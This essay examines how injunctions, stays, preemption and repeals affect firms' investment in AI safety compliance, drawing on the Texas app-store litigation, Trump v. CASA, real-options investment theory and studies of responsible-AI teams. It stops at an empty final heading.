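# How lawsuits, preemption fights and reversals affect firms' investment in AI safety compliance

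## How AI rules gain and lose legal force, and what compliance consists of

Most American laws written specifically for AI safety are state laws. California and New York have passed statutes for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Colorado has passed one on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Such laws require firms to assess risks, test models, report incidents and keep records, which takes money and time. Some have come under attack before or soon after taking effect, through lawsuits, federal threats to override state law, and revisions by the legislatures that passed them. Whether firms keep investing in compliance depends in part on how a legal duty gains and loses force, and on what a firm has to build to meet it.

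Apple's experience with a Texas law shows how a rule can be blocked and revived within months. The App Store Accountability Act, or SB 2420, regulates app stores rather than AI, but its duties resemble those in AI statutes. It requires app stores to check the ages of users in Texas and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, and Apple had already released the software that app developers would need. On 23 December 2025, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked enforcement. Within hours, Choy (2025) reported in *Apple to Pause App Age Verification Plan After Texas Law Blocked* that Apple had paused its plans. On 28 May 2026, a federal appeals court put the law back in force in a two-paragraph order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for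 Apps* (2026). Apple announced on 3 June that the rules would apply to new Texas accounts from the following day, PPC Land (2026) reported. On 4 June, the appeals court replaced its short order with a reasoned one. By 7 July, the Supreme Court had declined to intervene, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026), told clients that many companies had paused their preparations after the December ruling and should promptly resume them. This is regulatory whiplash, in which courts, agencies or legislatures repeatedly switch a legal duty on and off within the time a firm needs to comply. It shortens the compliance runway, the time between final rules and the date on which duties bind, and puts a firm's compliance capacity at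 risk. That capacity consists of the people, procedures, tests, records and tools that let the firm meet a legal duty and show that it has.

### Six ways a duty can lapse or return

Courts account for only some of the switching. Congress, state legislatures and enforcement agencies can each do it as well, at very different speeds.

| Route | Who decides | Typical speed | Whom it protects | Can the duty come back? |
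|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | A trial judge | Weeks or months after the suit begins | The plaintiffs, and others only in some cases | Yes, on appeal or at final judgment |
| Stay | Usually a higher court | Days to months | Regulated firms if it suspends the rule; the government if it suspends an injunction | Yes, and a stay of an injunction is itself how a duty returns |
| Final vacatur of a federal agency rule | The reviewing court, at the end of the case | Often years | By long practice, everyone | Yes, on appeal or if the agency writes a new rule |
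| Preemption by statute | Congress | Months or years | Everyone the federal statute covers | Only if Congress changes the statute or courts read it narrowly |
| Decision not to enforce | An agency head or attorney general | A day | Everyone, but only against that enforcer | Yes, at any time |
| Repeal or replacement | The legislature that passed the law | Usually one session | Everyone | Only through new legislation, though a replacement may keep some old duties |

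A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops enforcement of a rule while the court decides the case. The plaintiff must normally show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money damages cannot compensate for. In Texas, two groups sued in October and won injunctions before Christmas.

A preliminary injunction can leave a law's status unsettled for years. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code requires online services that children are likely to use to carry out data-protection impact assessments, among other duties. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the litigation over the law. A judge blocked the entire statute in September 2023. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, undid most of that order in August 2024. In March 2026, two and a half years after the first order, there was still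 no final judgment, and the Ninth Circuit narrowed the injunction then in force so that several duties could take effect while the case continued.

A stay temporarily suspends a rule or another court's order. In deciding whether to grant one, a court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether the applicant faces irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. A state defending its own statute meets much of this test almost automatically. In the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the reasoned order in the app-store case, the judges held that a state necessarily suffers irreparable harm when a court blocks its law, and that the state's interest and the public's coincide. The outcome then depended almost entirely on the judges' early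 view of the merits. The unexplained order from the week before was an administrative stay, which applies while judges consider the motion, and it restored the duty just as effectively.

Stays and injunctions can also overlap. In January 2025 the Supreme Court stayed an injunction against a federal rule that required companies to report their owners, but the duty remained suspended because a second judge had separately blocked the rule. Business Law Today's *The Corporate Transparency Act Is Still on Pause, but Less So* warned that if the second order also fell, companies that had let the original deadlines pass might be retroactively in default.

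Final vacatur is a remedy in federal administrative law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal agencies, a court that finds a rule unlawful can "set aside" the rule, and the agency must then appeal or start again. The Act does not cover state AI statutes. A ruling that a statute is unlawful does not technically erase it from the code, according to Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief in Administrative Law*. A higher court can therefore make an invalidated state AI statute enforceable again.

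Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing, while ceiling preemption sets a federal standard that states may not exceed. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. The current federal campaign against state AI laws has so far relied on a weaker tool, an executive order of December 2025 that led the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force the next month. The law firm Baker Botts explains that creating the task force does not by itself displace any state law, and that a state law remains binding until the Commerce Department refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction.

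Officials who decline to enforce a law can act faster than anyone else on the list. The Treasury unit in charge of the ownership rule has moved filing dates by posting alerts on its website. But a decision not to enforce gives a firm little security, because the next official can reverse it and it does not bind others who have a right to sue. The Texas app-store law allows consumer remedies alongside the attorney general's powers, so consumers could still sue a firm even if the attorney general promised leniency.

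Repeal ends firms' obligations most clearly, but legislatures more often postpone or rewrite AI laws. Colorado's legislature moved the start of its AI law from February to June 2026. After a rewrite, a firm has to work out which of its preparations the law still requires.

### *Trump v. CASA* and the firm that did not sue

Until the summer of 2025, a firm could often benefit from a lawsuit it had not joined, because federal judges issued "universal" injunctions that barred enforcement against anyone. The Supreme Court largely ended that in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, decided by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. The case concerned an executive order restricting birthright citizenship, which three trial judges had blocked nationwide. The majority did not rule on the order itself. It held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, because their power to grant injunctions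 comes from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which covers only the kinds of remedy that courts of equity traditionally gave when the country was founded. An injunction may go no further than "complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue."

The limit is on whom an injunction protects, so a firm that wins one is protected wherever it operates, but its competitors outside the case are not. Others outside the case may still benefit incidentally. In the Court's example, ordering a neighbour to turn off loud music for one plaintiff also gives the rest of the street some quiet.

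*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the decision left more room for broad relief than the Trump administration has claimed. Sohoni, a Stanford law professor who filed a brief on the losing side, describes four remaining routes, some of which would be much more useful against an AI law than others.

The first route is complete relief, which can justify a universal injunction when nothing narrower would work. On remand from *CASA*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a universal injunction for a group of states, reasoning that people move across state lines and an order covering only some places would not protect those states from harm. But a court can excuse one developer from publishing a safety framework and leave the duty on the rest, so this route looks weak for most AI safety rules.

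Vacatur under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is stronger but reaches only federal agency rules, and lawyers dispute how broadly it applies. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts that in 2022 the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that "set aside" means set aside only for the parties, a position Chief Justice Roberts called "fairly radical." Notice & Comment's *APA Vacatur and the Complete-Relief Principle* takes a middle view, which would allow vacatur only where the plaintiff cannot otherwise get complete relief. Sohoni argues against both positions using the method of *CASA*, where the majority read the 1789 Act partly in the light of what courts did over the following decades. Courts were striking down agency rules for everyone within a few decades of the APA's passage in 1946, so the same method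 ought to favour universal vacatur. The argument is good, but the Court expressly left the question open and could still decide against universal vacatur.

Class actions let one plaintiff win an order for a whole group. Four justices in *CASA* expected judges to protect such groups provisionally, before formally certifying them, and the majority did not object. Less than two weeks after the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order again on behalf of a class. But the rules require a class so large that adding each member to the suit individually would be impractical. Thousands of employers using hiring software could probably meet that condition, but the handful of companies that train frontier models probably could not.

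That leaves suits by associations and by states. A technology firm is most likely to rely on a suit by a trade group, and the Texas litigation shows the limits of this approach. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Judge Blocks Texas's App Store Accountability Act as Unconstitutional Speech Restriction* (2025) said that the injunction stopped enforcement "against any entity." The Fifth Circuit judges thought an injunction that broad probably exceeded a federal court's power. They wrote that any relief would cover the named student plaintiffs and "any identified members" of the association. This view was provisional and concerned the last of five errors the judges found, so it does not settle the law even in Texas. But it matches what Regulatory Oversight (2025) predicted soon after *CASA*, which was that the decision's logic would apply to state statutes as well as federal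 orders and might push challengers into state courts, which often have wider powers over matters within the state.

A firm that did not sue therefore has to assume that the duty binds it on the original date, even if others have won an injunction. It can comply, join the case, or join the trade group and accept that it may have to be identified in court. It can also bet that a rival's early victory will discourage the state from enforcing against anyone else. A firm outside the lawsuit now delays investment at its own risk, although economists have a respectable argument for waiting until a legal question is settled. It may also face a competitor that has an injunction and no compliance costs. Uniform answers will tend to come late, from the Supreme Court, whose rulings bind every lower court. Notice & Comment reports that Justice Kavanaugh expects the Court to decide often whether major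 federal laws and executive actions are in effect during the several years before a final decision.

### What a firm has to build

AI safety laws impose different duties, but compliance has roughly seven parts. A risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. Model testing provides evidence for the assessment, for example by measuring how much a model helps with a cyberattack. In a published safety framework, the developer tells the public which risks it tests for and what it will do if the results are bad. Incident reporting requires a way to notice failures, someone with authority to decide which ones to report, and a channel to the regulator. In an outside audit, independent experts check the developer's claims. The developer also needs records to prove it did this work, and staff to carry it out.

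A competent team can draft a framework in weeks if the practices it describes already exist. Auditing takes much longer, because no single firm controls the supply of auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have expertise across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They call for a rapid increase in the number of audit providers and a system to accredit them. They also define four levels of audit assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so companies could not currently comply with a law that required them, however much they spent.

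Staffing is probably the other slow part of compliance, since a firm has to find people with scarce skills and then give them time to learn its systems. Staff are also easy to lose. A company that reassigns its evaluation team when a judge blocks a law cannot count on getting it back when an appeals court acts five months later.

Keeping records costs little per day, but nobody can go back and make them later. If a developer stops logging its test results and safety decisions during an injunction, the gap is permanent, and it will matter if the duty returns with its original dates. Test results themselves go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model, the software around it, or both. The testing equipment and the knowledge of how to run it last longer.

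How much a firm loses when a rule falls depends on how much of its compliance spending it cannot recover (sunk cost) and how much the work is still worth to it (residual value). Apple did fairly well. When it paused in Texas in December 2025, it said the same developer tools could serve laws coming into effect in Utah and Louisiana, according to 9to5Mac. For an AI company, the reusable parts would be the staff, testing tools, logs and incident-reporting channels, all of which another state's law or a large customer might require anyway. Legal analysis of one statute's definitions and forms prepared for one state's regulator have little use elsewhere. Nor does paperwork produced only to qualify for a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it has taken specified steps. The Texas law has one for developers who rely in good faith on the age data an app store gives them,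 but proof that they met its terms is worth little once the liability is gone.

By this assessment, the parts of compliance that take longest to build are mostly the ones that keep their value. That gives firms some reason to protect those parts first when a court suspends a rule, although a firm short of money may not do so.

### Compliance spending, safety spending and safety

Compliance spending is what a firm pays to meet a legal duty and to show that it has met it. Safety spending is what it pays to make its systems less likely to cause harm, whether or not a law requires it. Some spending is both, such as the cost of a legally required test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Paying a lawyer to write a memo on whether a statute covers the firm is only compliance spending. If no law requires it, research on making models more honest is only safety spending.

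Neither budget measures actual safety, meaning how much harm the systems do or are likely to do. Money can go into safety work that fails, or into audits that satisfy a statute and find nothing. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise." At the lower assurance levels, even careful auditors currently rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet attainable.

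The Texas case shows how much these measures can differ. Between December and June, Apple had most of its compliance capacity in place. Developers could already try its tools in a test environment, 9to5Mac reported. An observer who counted spending or finished software would have rated the company well prepared, but no child opening a new account in Texas had yet received the protection the law was meant to give. Measuring spending can also wrongly suggest a loss of safety. If an AI developer cuts its compliance budget after an injunction, and the money had been paying for one state's forms, the cut does not make its models more dangerous.

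## The view that legal doubt makes firms wait

After Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI law at a special session in August 2025, Littler, an employment law firm, suggested that Colorado employers consider a "wait-and-see" approach to compliance. Every bill to amend the law in that session would have cut it back substantially, so an overhaul looked likely.

Since about 1980, economists have been working out when it makes sense for a firm to wait before investing. Roughly, a firm gains by waiting if it cannot recover the money once spent and will learn fairly soon whether the spending was necessary. Spending on compliance with a contested AI law often meets both conditions. On this view, lawsuits and threats to rewrite the law lead firms to put off hiring staff and building tests and controls, and even some firms that expect the law to survive will hold back.

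### Sunk cost and the option to wait

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) starts from the premise that firms cannot recover the money they put into most large investments but can choose when to spend it. A steel plant is useful only for making steel, so its resale value falls just when the owner would want to sell. Hiring can be partly irreversible too, because recruiting, training and dismissing people all cost money. Hiring is probably the closer comparison for AI safety compliance, which depends heavily on scarce staff.

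Pindyck's main example is a factory that costs $800 to build and then produces one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. The usual business-school rule is to go ahead with any project whose expected value exceeds its cost. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has gone up, can expect a profit worth $386 today. It loses a year of sales but avoids being stuck with the factory if the price falls. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting.

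A firm that builds gives up the option to wait, so Pindyck counts the lost option as part of the cost of building. The same reasoning applies to any source of uncertainty, and Pindyck lists government policy as one possible source. A government that wants more investment may therefore do better to make its policies stable and credible than to offer tax incentives.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1983, Bernanke (1980) concludes that a firm should commit to an investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that it will regret the commitment, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Only potential bad news matters, because a firm that would have invested anyway gains nothing by learning a year early that the project is even better than it thought. The rule holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

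Other economists applied the argument to public policy. Viscusi (1983) showed that, when investment is irreversible, doubt about future environmental rules leads firms to install fewer pollution controls and expand less. Teisberg (1993), in *Capital Investment Strategies under Uncertain Regulation*, used the argument to explain why American electric utilities had been delaying investment and choosing smaller plants that took less time to build. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, modelled a firm that knows a tax change is coming but does not know the new rate. The firm temporarily stops investing, saves up its projects, and launches them after the announcement, which produces a temporary boom. *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, was the first book-length treatment of the approach and covered new staff and new products as well as equipment.

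### When a firm should build now

In a small model of how this applies to AI rules, a firm believes that a contested rule will survive in court with probability p. The firm can build its compliance programme now at cost K, or wait for the courts and, if the rule survives, build in a rush at a higher cost R. In that case it also bears L, the fines, claims and lost business from not having been ready during the gap. If the firm builds now and the rule falls, the work has residual value S.

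Building now costs K for certain, but the firm keeps S if the rule falls, so the average cost is K − (1 − p)S. Waiting costs nothing if the rule falls and R + L if it survives, so the average cost is p(R + L). The firm should build now if

K − (1 − p)S ≤ p(R + L),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (K − S) / (R + L − S).

In an invented example, K is 10, R is 14 and L is 2, all in millions of dollars. The calculation does not discount later spending, although a dollar spent later costs a firm slightly less than a dollar spent today.

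| Residual value (S) | Average cost of building now if p = 50% | Average cost of waiting if p = 50% | Build now if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 25% |

In the top row, a firm that gives the rule a 60% chance of surviving should still wait. Waiting is cheaper on average, even though the firm thinks it will probably have to build the programme and that building late will cost 60% more once the exposure is included.

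The condition is another form of Bernanke's rule and can also be written as p(R + L − K) ≥ (1 − p)(K − S). The left side is the extra cost of being late ($6 million here) multiplied by the chance that the firm will need the programme. The right side is the money wasted if the legal rule falls, multiplied by the chance that it does. With S at zero and p at 62.5%, each side is $3.75 million.

Residual value accounts for most of the differences in the table, and it varies widely within one compliance programme. Reusable parts, such as test tools and logs, resemble the bottom row, while legal analysis of a single statute resembles the top row. A firm that applied the formula to each part separately would therefore keep building much of its testing capacity during a lawsuit that it expected the state to lose, and would have the strongest reason to delay work that only one law requires.

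The threshold also depends on a firm's exposure. If a firm stayed out of a lawsuit and the injunction therefore covered only its competitors, raising the firm's L from $2 million to $10 million, the threshold in the top row would fall from 62.5% to about 42%.

### Cheap and reversible substitutes

*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) adds a third choice to the two the firm has had so far, which is to do something cheaper in the meantime. It covers coal-fired power plants in Florida, Minnesota and Texas, three states that had asked a court to release them from a federal air-pollution rule.

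Dorsey's model has two periods, and in each a plant pays for every unit of pollution it emits. The plant knows the first-period price, but the second-period price will be high if the strict rule survives, which happens with probability ρ, and lower otherwise. The plant can install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, or buy coal with less sulphur in it. A scrubber is expensive and permanent but makes further reductions cheap. Low-sulphur coal costs more per unit of pollution avoided, but the plant can stop buying it at any time. Scrubber prices vary from plant to plant. Each owner compares the expected cost of installing one now with the expected cost of deciding after the ruling, so owners whose scrubbers would cost less than a certain amount install immediately and the rest wait.

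Dorsey derives four results for a fall in ρ:

1. Fewer plants install scrubbers in the first period.
2. Total emissions in the first period are higher.
3. Plants without scrubbers together achieve more reductions through cleaner coal, because there are more such plants.
4. If the strict rule does survive, more plants install scrubbers in the second period.

The first three results are "weak", meaning that the quantity might also stay the same. The formula above reproduces the cut-off. Suppose rushing adds $4 million to any firm's costs, L is $2 million and S is zero. If firms think the rule has an 80% chance, those with costs of up to $24 million build now. If a lawsuit lowers that to 50%, only those with costs of up to $6 million do.

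For an AI company, the equivalent of the scrubber would be test infrastructure: the computing set-up for dangerous-capability tests, the staff who design them, and the logging that preserves the results. The equivalent of the low-sulphur coal would be a written policy adapted from a template, or a few weeks of advice from outside counsel. A firm can buy either quickly and stop paying at any time. Such purchases also fit some of the advice firms receive. With enforcement of Colorado's law paused in 2026, Baker McKenzie told companies to watch the legislature, the rulemaking and the litigation closely and to stay prepared. Watching costs little, but each company decides how much to spend on staying prepared.

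Cheap measures can make waiting more attractive. In the example with S at zero, if $500,000 of policies and legal advice would show enough good faith to remove the $2 million exposure, waiting with the paperwork costs 0.5 + 14p, in millions of dollars. A firm should then do nothing if it puts the rule's chances below 25%, buy the paperwork and wait if it puts them between 25% and about 68%, and build if it puts them higher. Without the paperwork option, it would build at anything above 62.5%.

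The comparison with coal is imperfect because a policy document, unlike cleaner coal, reduces risk only if people act on it. The plants in Dorsey's model also had a reason to keep cutting emissions while they waited, because an older federal programme still charged them for each ton. If the first-period price were zero, a plant without a scrubber would not reduce its emissions at all. An AI developer's interim effort would similarly depend on pressure from sources other than the contested law, such as customers or another state's statute. That pressure may lead the developer to write documents but not to run tests. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company could draft a framework or a reporting procedure long before it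 could carry it out well.

### A lower chance of survival and a wider spread of outcomes

People often say that uncertainty deters investment, but a lawsuit can have two different effects. It can make the rule less likely to survive, and it can widen the range of possible outcomes. Dorsey points out that much of the classic theory studies a wider range with the average outcome held constant, whereas real policy uncertainty usually involves a change in the probability that a fixed policy will take effect.

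Delay becomes worthwhile only when the possible outcomes are far enough apart that some of them would change the firm's decision. In Pindyck's factory example, suppose that next year's price will be $110 or $90 instead of $150 or $50. The average is still $100, but the factory is now worth building even at the lower price, so a firm that waits learns nothing it can use. Its expected profit is about $273 if it waits and $300 if it builds today, so it should build today.

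A lower chance of survival is different because it reduces the average benefit of complying, so some firms would hold back even if they had no option to wait. Suppose the firm in the top row of the table could not comply late, and would lose $40 million if the rule survived and it had no programme. It would build one at any p of 25% or more. The chance to comply late raises that threshold to 62.5%. Below 25%, the firm would not build even without that chance, while between 25% and 62.5% it holds back because it can decide later. An outside observer sees no programme in either case, so a fall in spending during a lawsuit does not by itself prove that firms are using the option to wait.

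Policy uncertainty does not always delay investment. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, noted that tax rates tend to stay constant for years and then jump, and found that this kind of uncertainty can speed investment up. For example, a firm that expects to lose a tax credit has a reason to invest while the credit lasts. A contested safety duty usually creates the opposite incentive, because a firm may put off investing in compliance if it expects the duty to be removed.

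### What an earlier ruling would change

Faster courts might not always produce more investment. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) shows why, using the example of a coal generator that must decide once and for all whether to leave the market.

The generator expects profits of $150 million before regulatory costs if it stays. A new rule would require $200 million of pollution equipment, and the Supreme Court has a 50% chance of upholding it. If the generator must decide before the ruling, the rule's expected cost is $100 million. Staying is still worth $50 million on average, so the generator stays. If the Court rules first, the generator leaves when the rule is upheld, so ruling earlier raises the chance of exit from zero to 50%.

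If the expected profits are only $50 million, staying would lose $50 million on average under a late ruling, so the generator leaves for certain. With an early ruling, it stays if the Court strikes the rule down, and the chance of exit falls from 100% to 50%. The effect of an early ruling depends on what the firm would have done under a late one.

The same is true of compliance spending. With S at zero, a firm that gives the rule a 70% chance will build now. If it had the ruling first, it would build only 70% of the time. A firm that gives the rule a 50% chance will wait, and half the time it will then build late and in a rush. With an early ruling, it would build on time in those cases. Either firm saves $3 million on average by knowing sooner. But an early ruling makes the confident firm build less often and the doubtful one build sooner, so its effect on an industry's total spending depends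 on how many firms of each kind the industry has.

### Where the argument weakens

Legal doubt gives firms a reason to wait only if it will be settled reasonably soon. Bernanke observed that uncertainty unlikely to be resolved soon does not affect the decision to invest, and in Stokey's model firms do not start delaying at once if the policy change is far off. A company learns little by waiting another quarter when a case moves as slowly as the one over California's children's design code. Regulatory reversals further weaken the reason to wait, because each ruling may be temporary. A firm may still decline to spend because it expects the rule to be overturned, but that decision has little to do with the option to wait.

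Slow construction can also reverse the prediction. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies firms, such as electric utilities, that must expand to meet uncertain demand. It finds that uncertainty delays investment when building is quick, but has much less effect when building takes a long time and can even bring investment forward. An AI developer that needs a year to assemble an evaluation team, and might get a month's notice from an appeals court, faces a similar problem, although its uncertainty is about a legal duty rather than demand. Its long period of unreadiness would be a large L in the formula.

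Delaying investment also does not necessarily reduce it permanently. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999) shows that a firm that cannot sell its capital may have more or less of it, even in the long run, than an otherwise identical firm that can. Irreversibility makes the firm reluctant to buy capital, but it also leaves the firm with capital it would rather sell. Teams and test systems set up before a lawsuit may similarly remain after it ends, although staff can resign.

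Competition can raise the cost of waiting. In Stokey's model, a firm can wait because nobody else is likely to take its project. If several investors could take the same opportunity, they would race for it. A developer's competitors can't take its compliance programme, but they can hire the few available auditors and evaluators first. If every firm waits for the same ruling, they will all try to hire these people at once, and R could be much higher than any of them had budgeted for. A firm that foresees this should start earlier. Firms may also invest early to influence rivals or customers. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that a generator may install pollution equipment partly to convince rivals that it intends to stay in the market, and a developer might commission an early audit to win over cautious customers. However, competition can discourage early spending if a rival already has an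 injunction.

Reputation is easier to fit into the formula. If a developer would lose customers or staff by visibly dropping its safety tests after a favourable ruling, the tests have a high residual value and the threshold falls. But outsiders and many managers cannot easily observe that value.

Managers may not reason this way. The formula requires a probability, and lawyers on the same case will often disagree about it. If Pindyck's criticism of the business-school rule is right, managers who follow that rule will often invest too early. A compliance chief who might be fired over a fine, but never over unnecessary preparation, also has a personal incentive to invest whatever the probability.

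Some evidence does suggest that firms wait. *Investment Responses to Tax Policy Under Uncertainty* (Guceri and Albinowski, 2019) compared two very similar investment subsidies that one country introduced two years apart, one in a stable period and one in a very uncertain period. Firms exposed to the uncertainty held off investing despite generous incentives, while firms sheltered from it still responded strongly. This supports the idea that uncertainty delays investment, as well as Pindyck's point about stability. But the uncertainty was economic, and firms could turn down the subsidy without breaking the law. A firm that delays meeting a legal duty may later be held liable.

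## The view that safety work pays off whatever the courts decide

Liability is one of several reasons a firm might not wait. The threshold formula favours building early when the work has a high residual value, and some people think most AI safety work does. They would expect a court ruling to change little beyond some paperwork for a bank that tests its lending model for bias, for example. The bank can show the same results to regulators in Colorado and Europe and to a cautious business partner. If the model discriminates, borrowers can sue under ordinary anti-discrimination law whether or not an AI statute is in force. And if the bank dismisses its testers when a judge blocks the statute, it may need many months to replace them.

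### One programme, several laws

One reason reuse strengthens the case for investing is that work that serves several laws is more likely to be needed. Suppose a firm needs the same test infrastructure for three state laws, each with a 50% chance of surviving, and the three challenges are unrelated. The chance that at least one law survives is 87.5%. In the earlier example, a firm whose work had no residual value needed a 62.5% chance before it would build, so it would build for the three laws together but not for any one alone.

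In practice the challenges are related, because Congress could displace all three laws at once. If there is a 30% chance of that, and each law still has a 50% chance of surviving overall, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 68%. Building is still the better choice for the firm, but only by a small margin.

A foreign law is a better hedge, since Congress cannot preempt it. The main candidate is the EU AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A developer could reuse much of its testing and incident-reporting work to comply with the frontier laws of California and New York, although the forms and deadlines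 differ.

The Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. It requires risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. A firm could reuse much of that work in Colorado, but not the EU's conformity assessments or registration process. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay weakens the case for any firm that had used the European deadline to justify its American preparations, since that deadline is now at least sixteen months later.

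The hedge also works only for firms that do business in Europe, so an employer that hires only in Denver gets nothing from it. Firms that do business there can also stop. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI projects, describes "regulatory flight", in which companies choose not to develop a technology in places with stricter rules.

### How expected law pays for safety teams

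A law can affect a firm's budget before the firm has to comply with it. The best evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. In the review, "responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments.

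More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and often had to fit evaluations into the time product teams left them. Practitioners described four ways to win more support: making the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and pointing to regulation. Pointing to regulation lets staff present safety work as a condition of operating in a market instead of an optional ethical exercise. This is particularly effective in companies that already have legal and compliance departments.

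Laws that have not yet taken effect help too. Staff cited the forthcoming EU AI Act as well as privacy rules that already applied. In one of the studies, researchers worked with developers and compliance specialists to design an impact-assessment template that fitted both the Act and the company's existing processes. Deng and colleagues conclude that the prospect of regulatory scrutiny often leads companies to write policies, create roles and set aside money before anyone enforces the law.

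This finding partly supports the view. If firms build because they expect a law, much of the work will exist by the time a court intervenes. But firms may also spend less once they doubt that the law will take effect. A head of safety might win a budget in the spring by telling the board that a law will bind in January. If a judge blocks the law in December, the company's systems are as risky as before, but the argument that won the budget is much weaker. The damage should be smaller if the head of safety can point to another law or an important customer.

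The size of this effect is uncertain. The review cites six studies for its main statement that regulation helps teams win funding, and the evidence is largely practitioners' own accounts of what persuaded their superiors. Most of the studies also concern conventional predictive systems, so the findings probably apply better to Colorado's law than to the laws on frontier developers.

The review more firmly supports the claim that a disbanded team is slow to rebuild. More than 120 studies found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the expertise to do it well. Many learn on the job from mentors and colleagues, so a company that lets its team go loses the people who would have trained the next one.

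### What customers and liability would pay for anyway

In two studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining how models reach their outputs gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted such explanations. An injunction against a statute does not remove that demand. Insurers that would have to pay for an accident also have reason to ask for test results before setting a premium.

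Negligence, product liability and consumer protection law still apply when a court suspends an AI statute, and a firm that can show careful testing will usually be better placed to defend itself. However, liability does not always encourage safety work. Chappidi and Singh list fear of lawsuits among the reasons organisations drop AI projects altogether. Testing also creates records, which a plaintiff could use to show that the company knew about a danger and released the product anyway.

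*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) bears on how much safety these pressures would produce without any statute. It models a market in which one company trains a language model and sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

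The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency separately over the access fee. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. If an agency's chatbot has had an effective amount N of safety training, the agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much accidents add to costs, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The provider's training helps every agency, but it suits each agency's business less well than training on the agency's own data. Each agency has a target level of safety, at which a little more training would cost as much as it saved. It tops up the provider's work until it reaches the target, and adds nothing if the provider has already done enough.

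The agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what each gains from a safer chatbot is business taken from the others. The provider may invest too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $6 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the provider can recover only half of those savings through its fees, it would get back $5 million and so would not do the training, even though the industry would be $4 million better off with it. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for the training, but each of them bargains alone.

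In this model, a legal minimum at or below the agencies' own target changes nothing. Tsoy does not discuss injunctions, but the same reasoning applies to them. If the agencies would choose a safety level of 100 without any law, a law that requires 80 has no effect, and neither does a court order blocking it. A law that requires 150 raises safety to 150, but if a court blocks it before the agencies have invested, they will go back to aiming for 100. So the view is right about undemanding laws but wrong about the laws that would have raised safety the most.

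The model also excludes catastrophic risks, which are a central concern of the frontier laws. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot gives bad booking advice, but it would probably lose very few over the risk that the underlying AI model could help a stranger attack a power grid. The market alone would likely produce little safety against risks like that, so even a modest law could matter.

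### The overtime rule that never took effect

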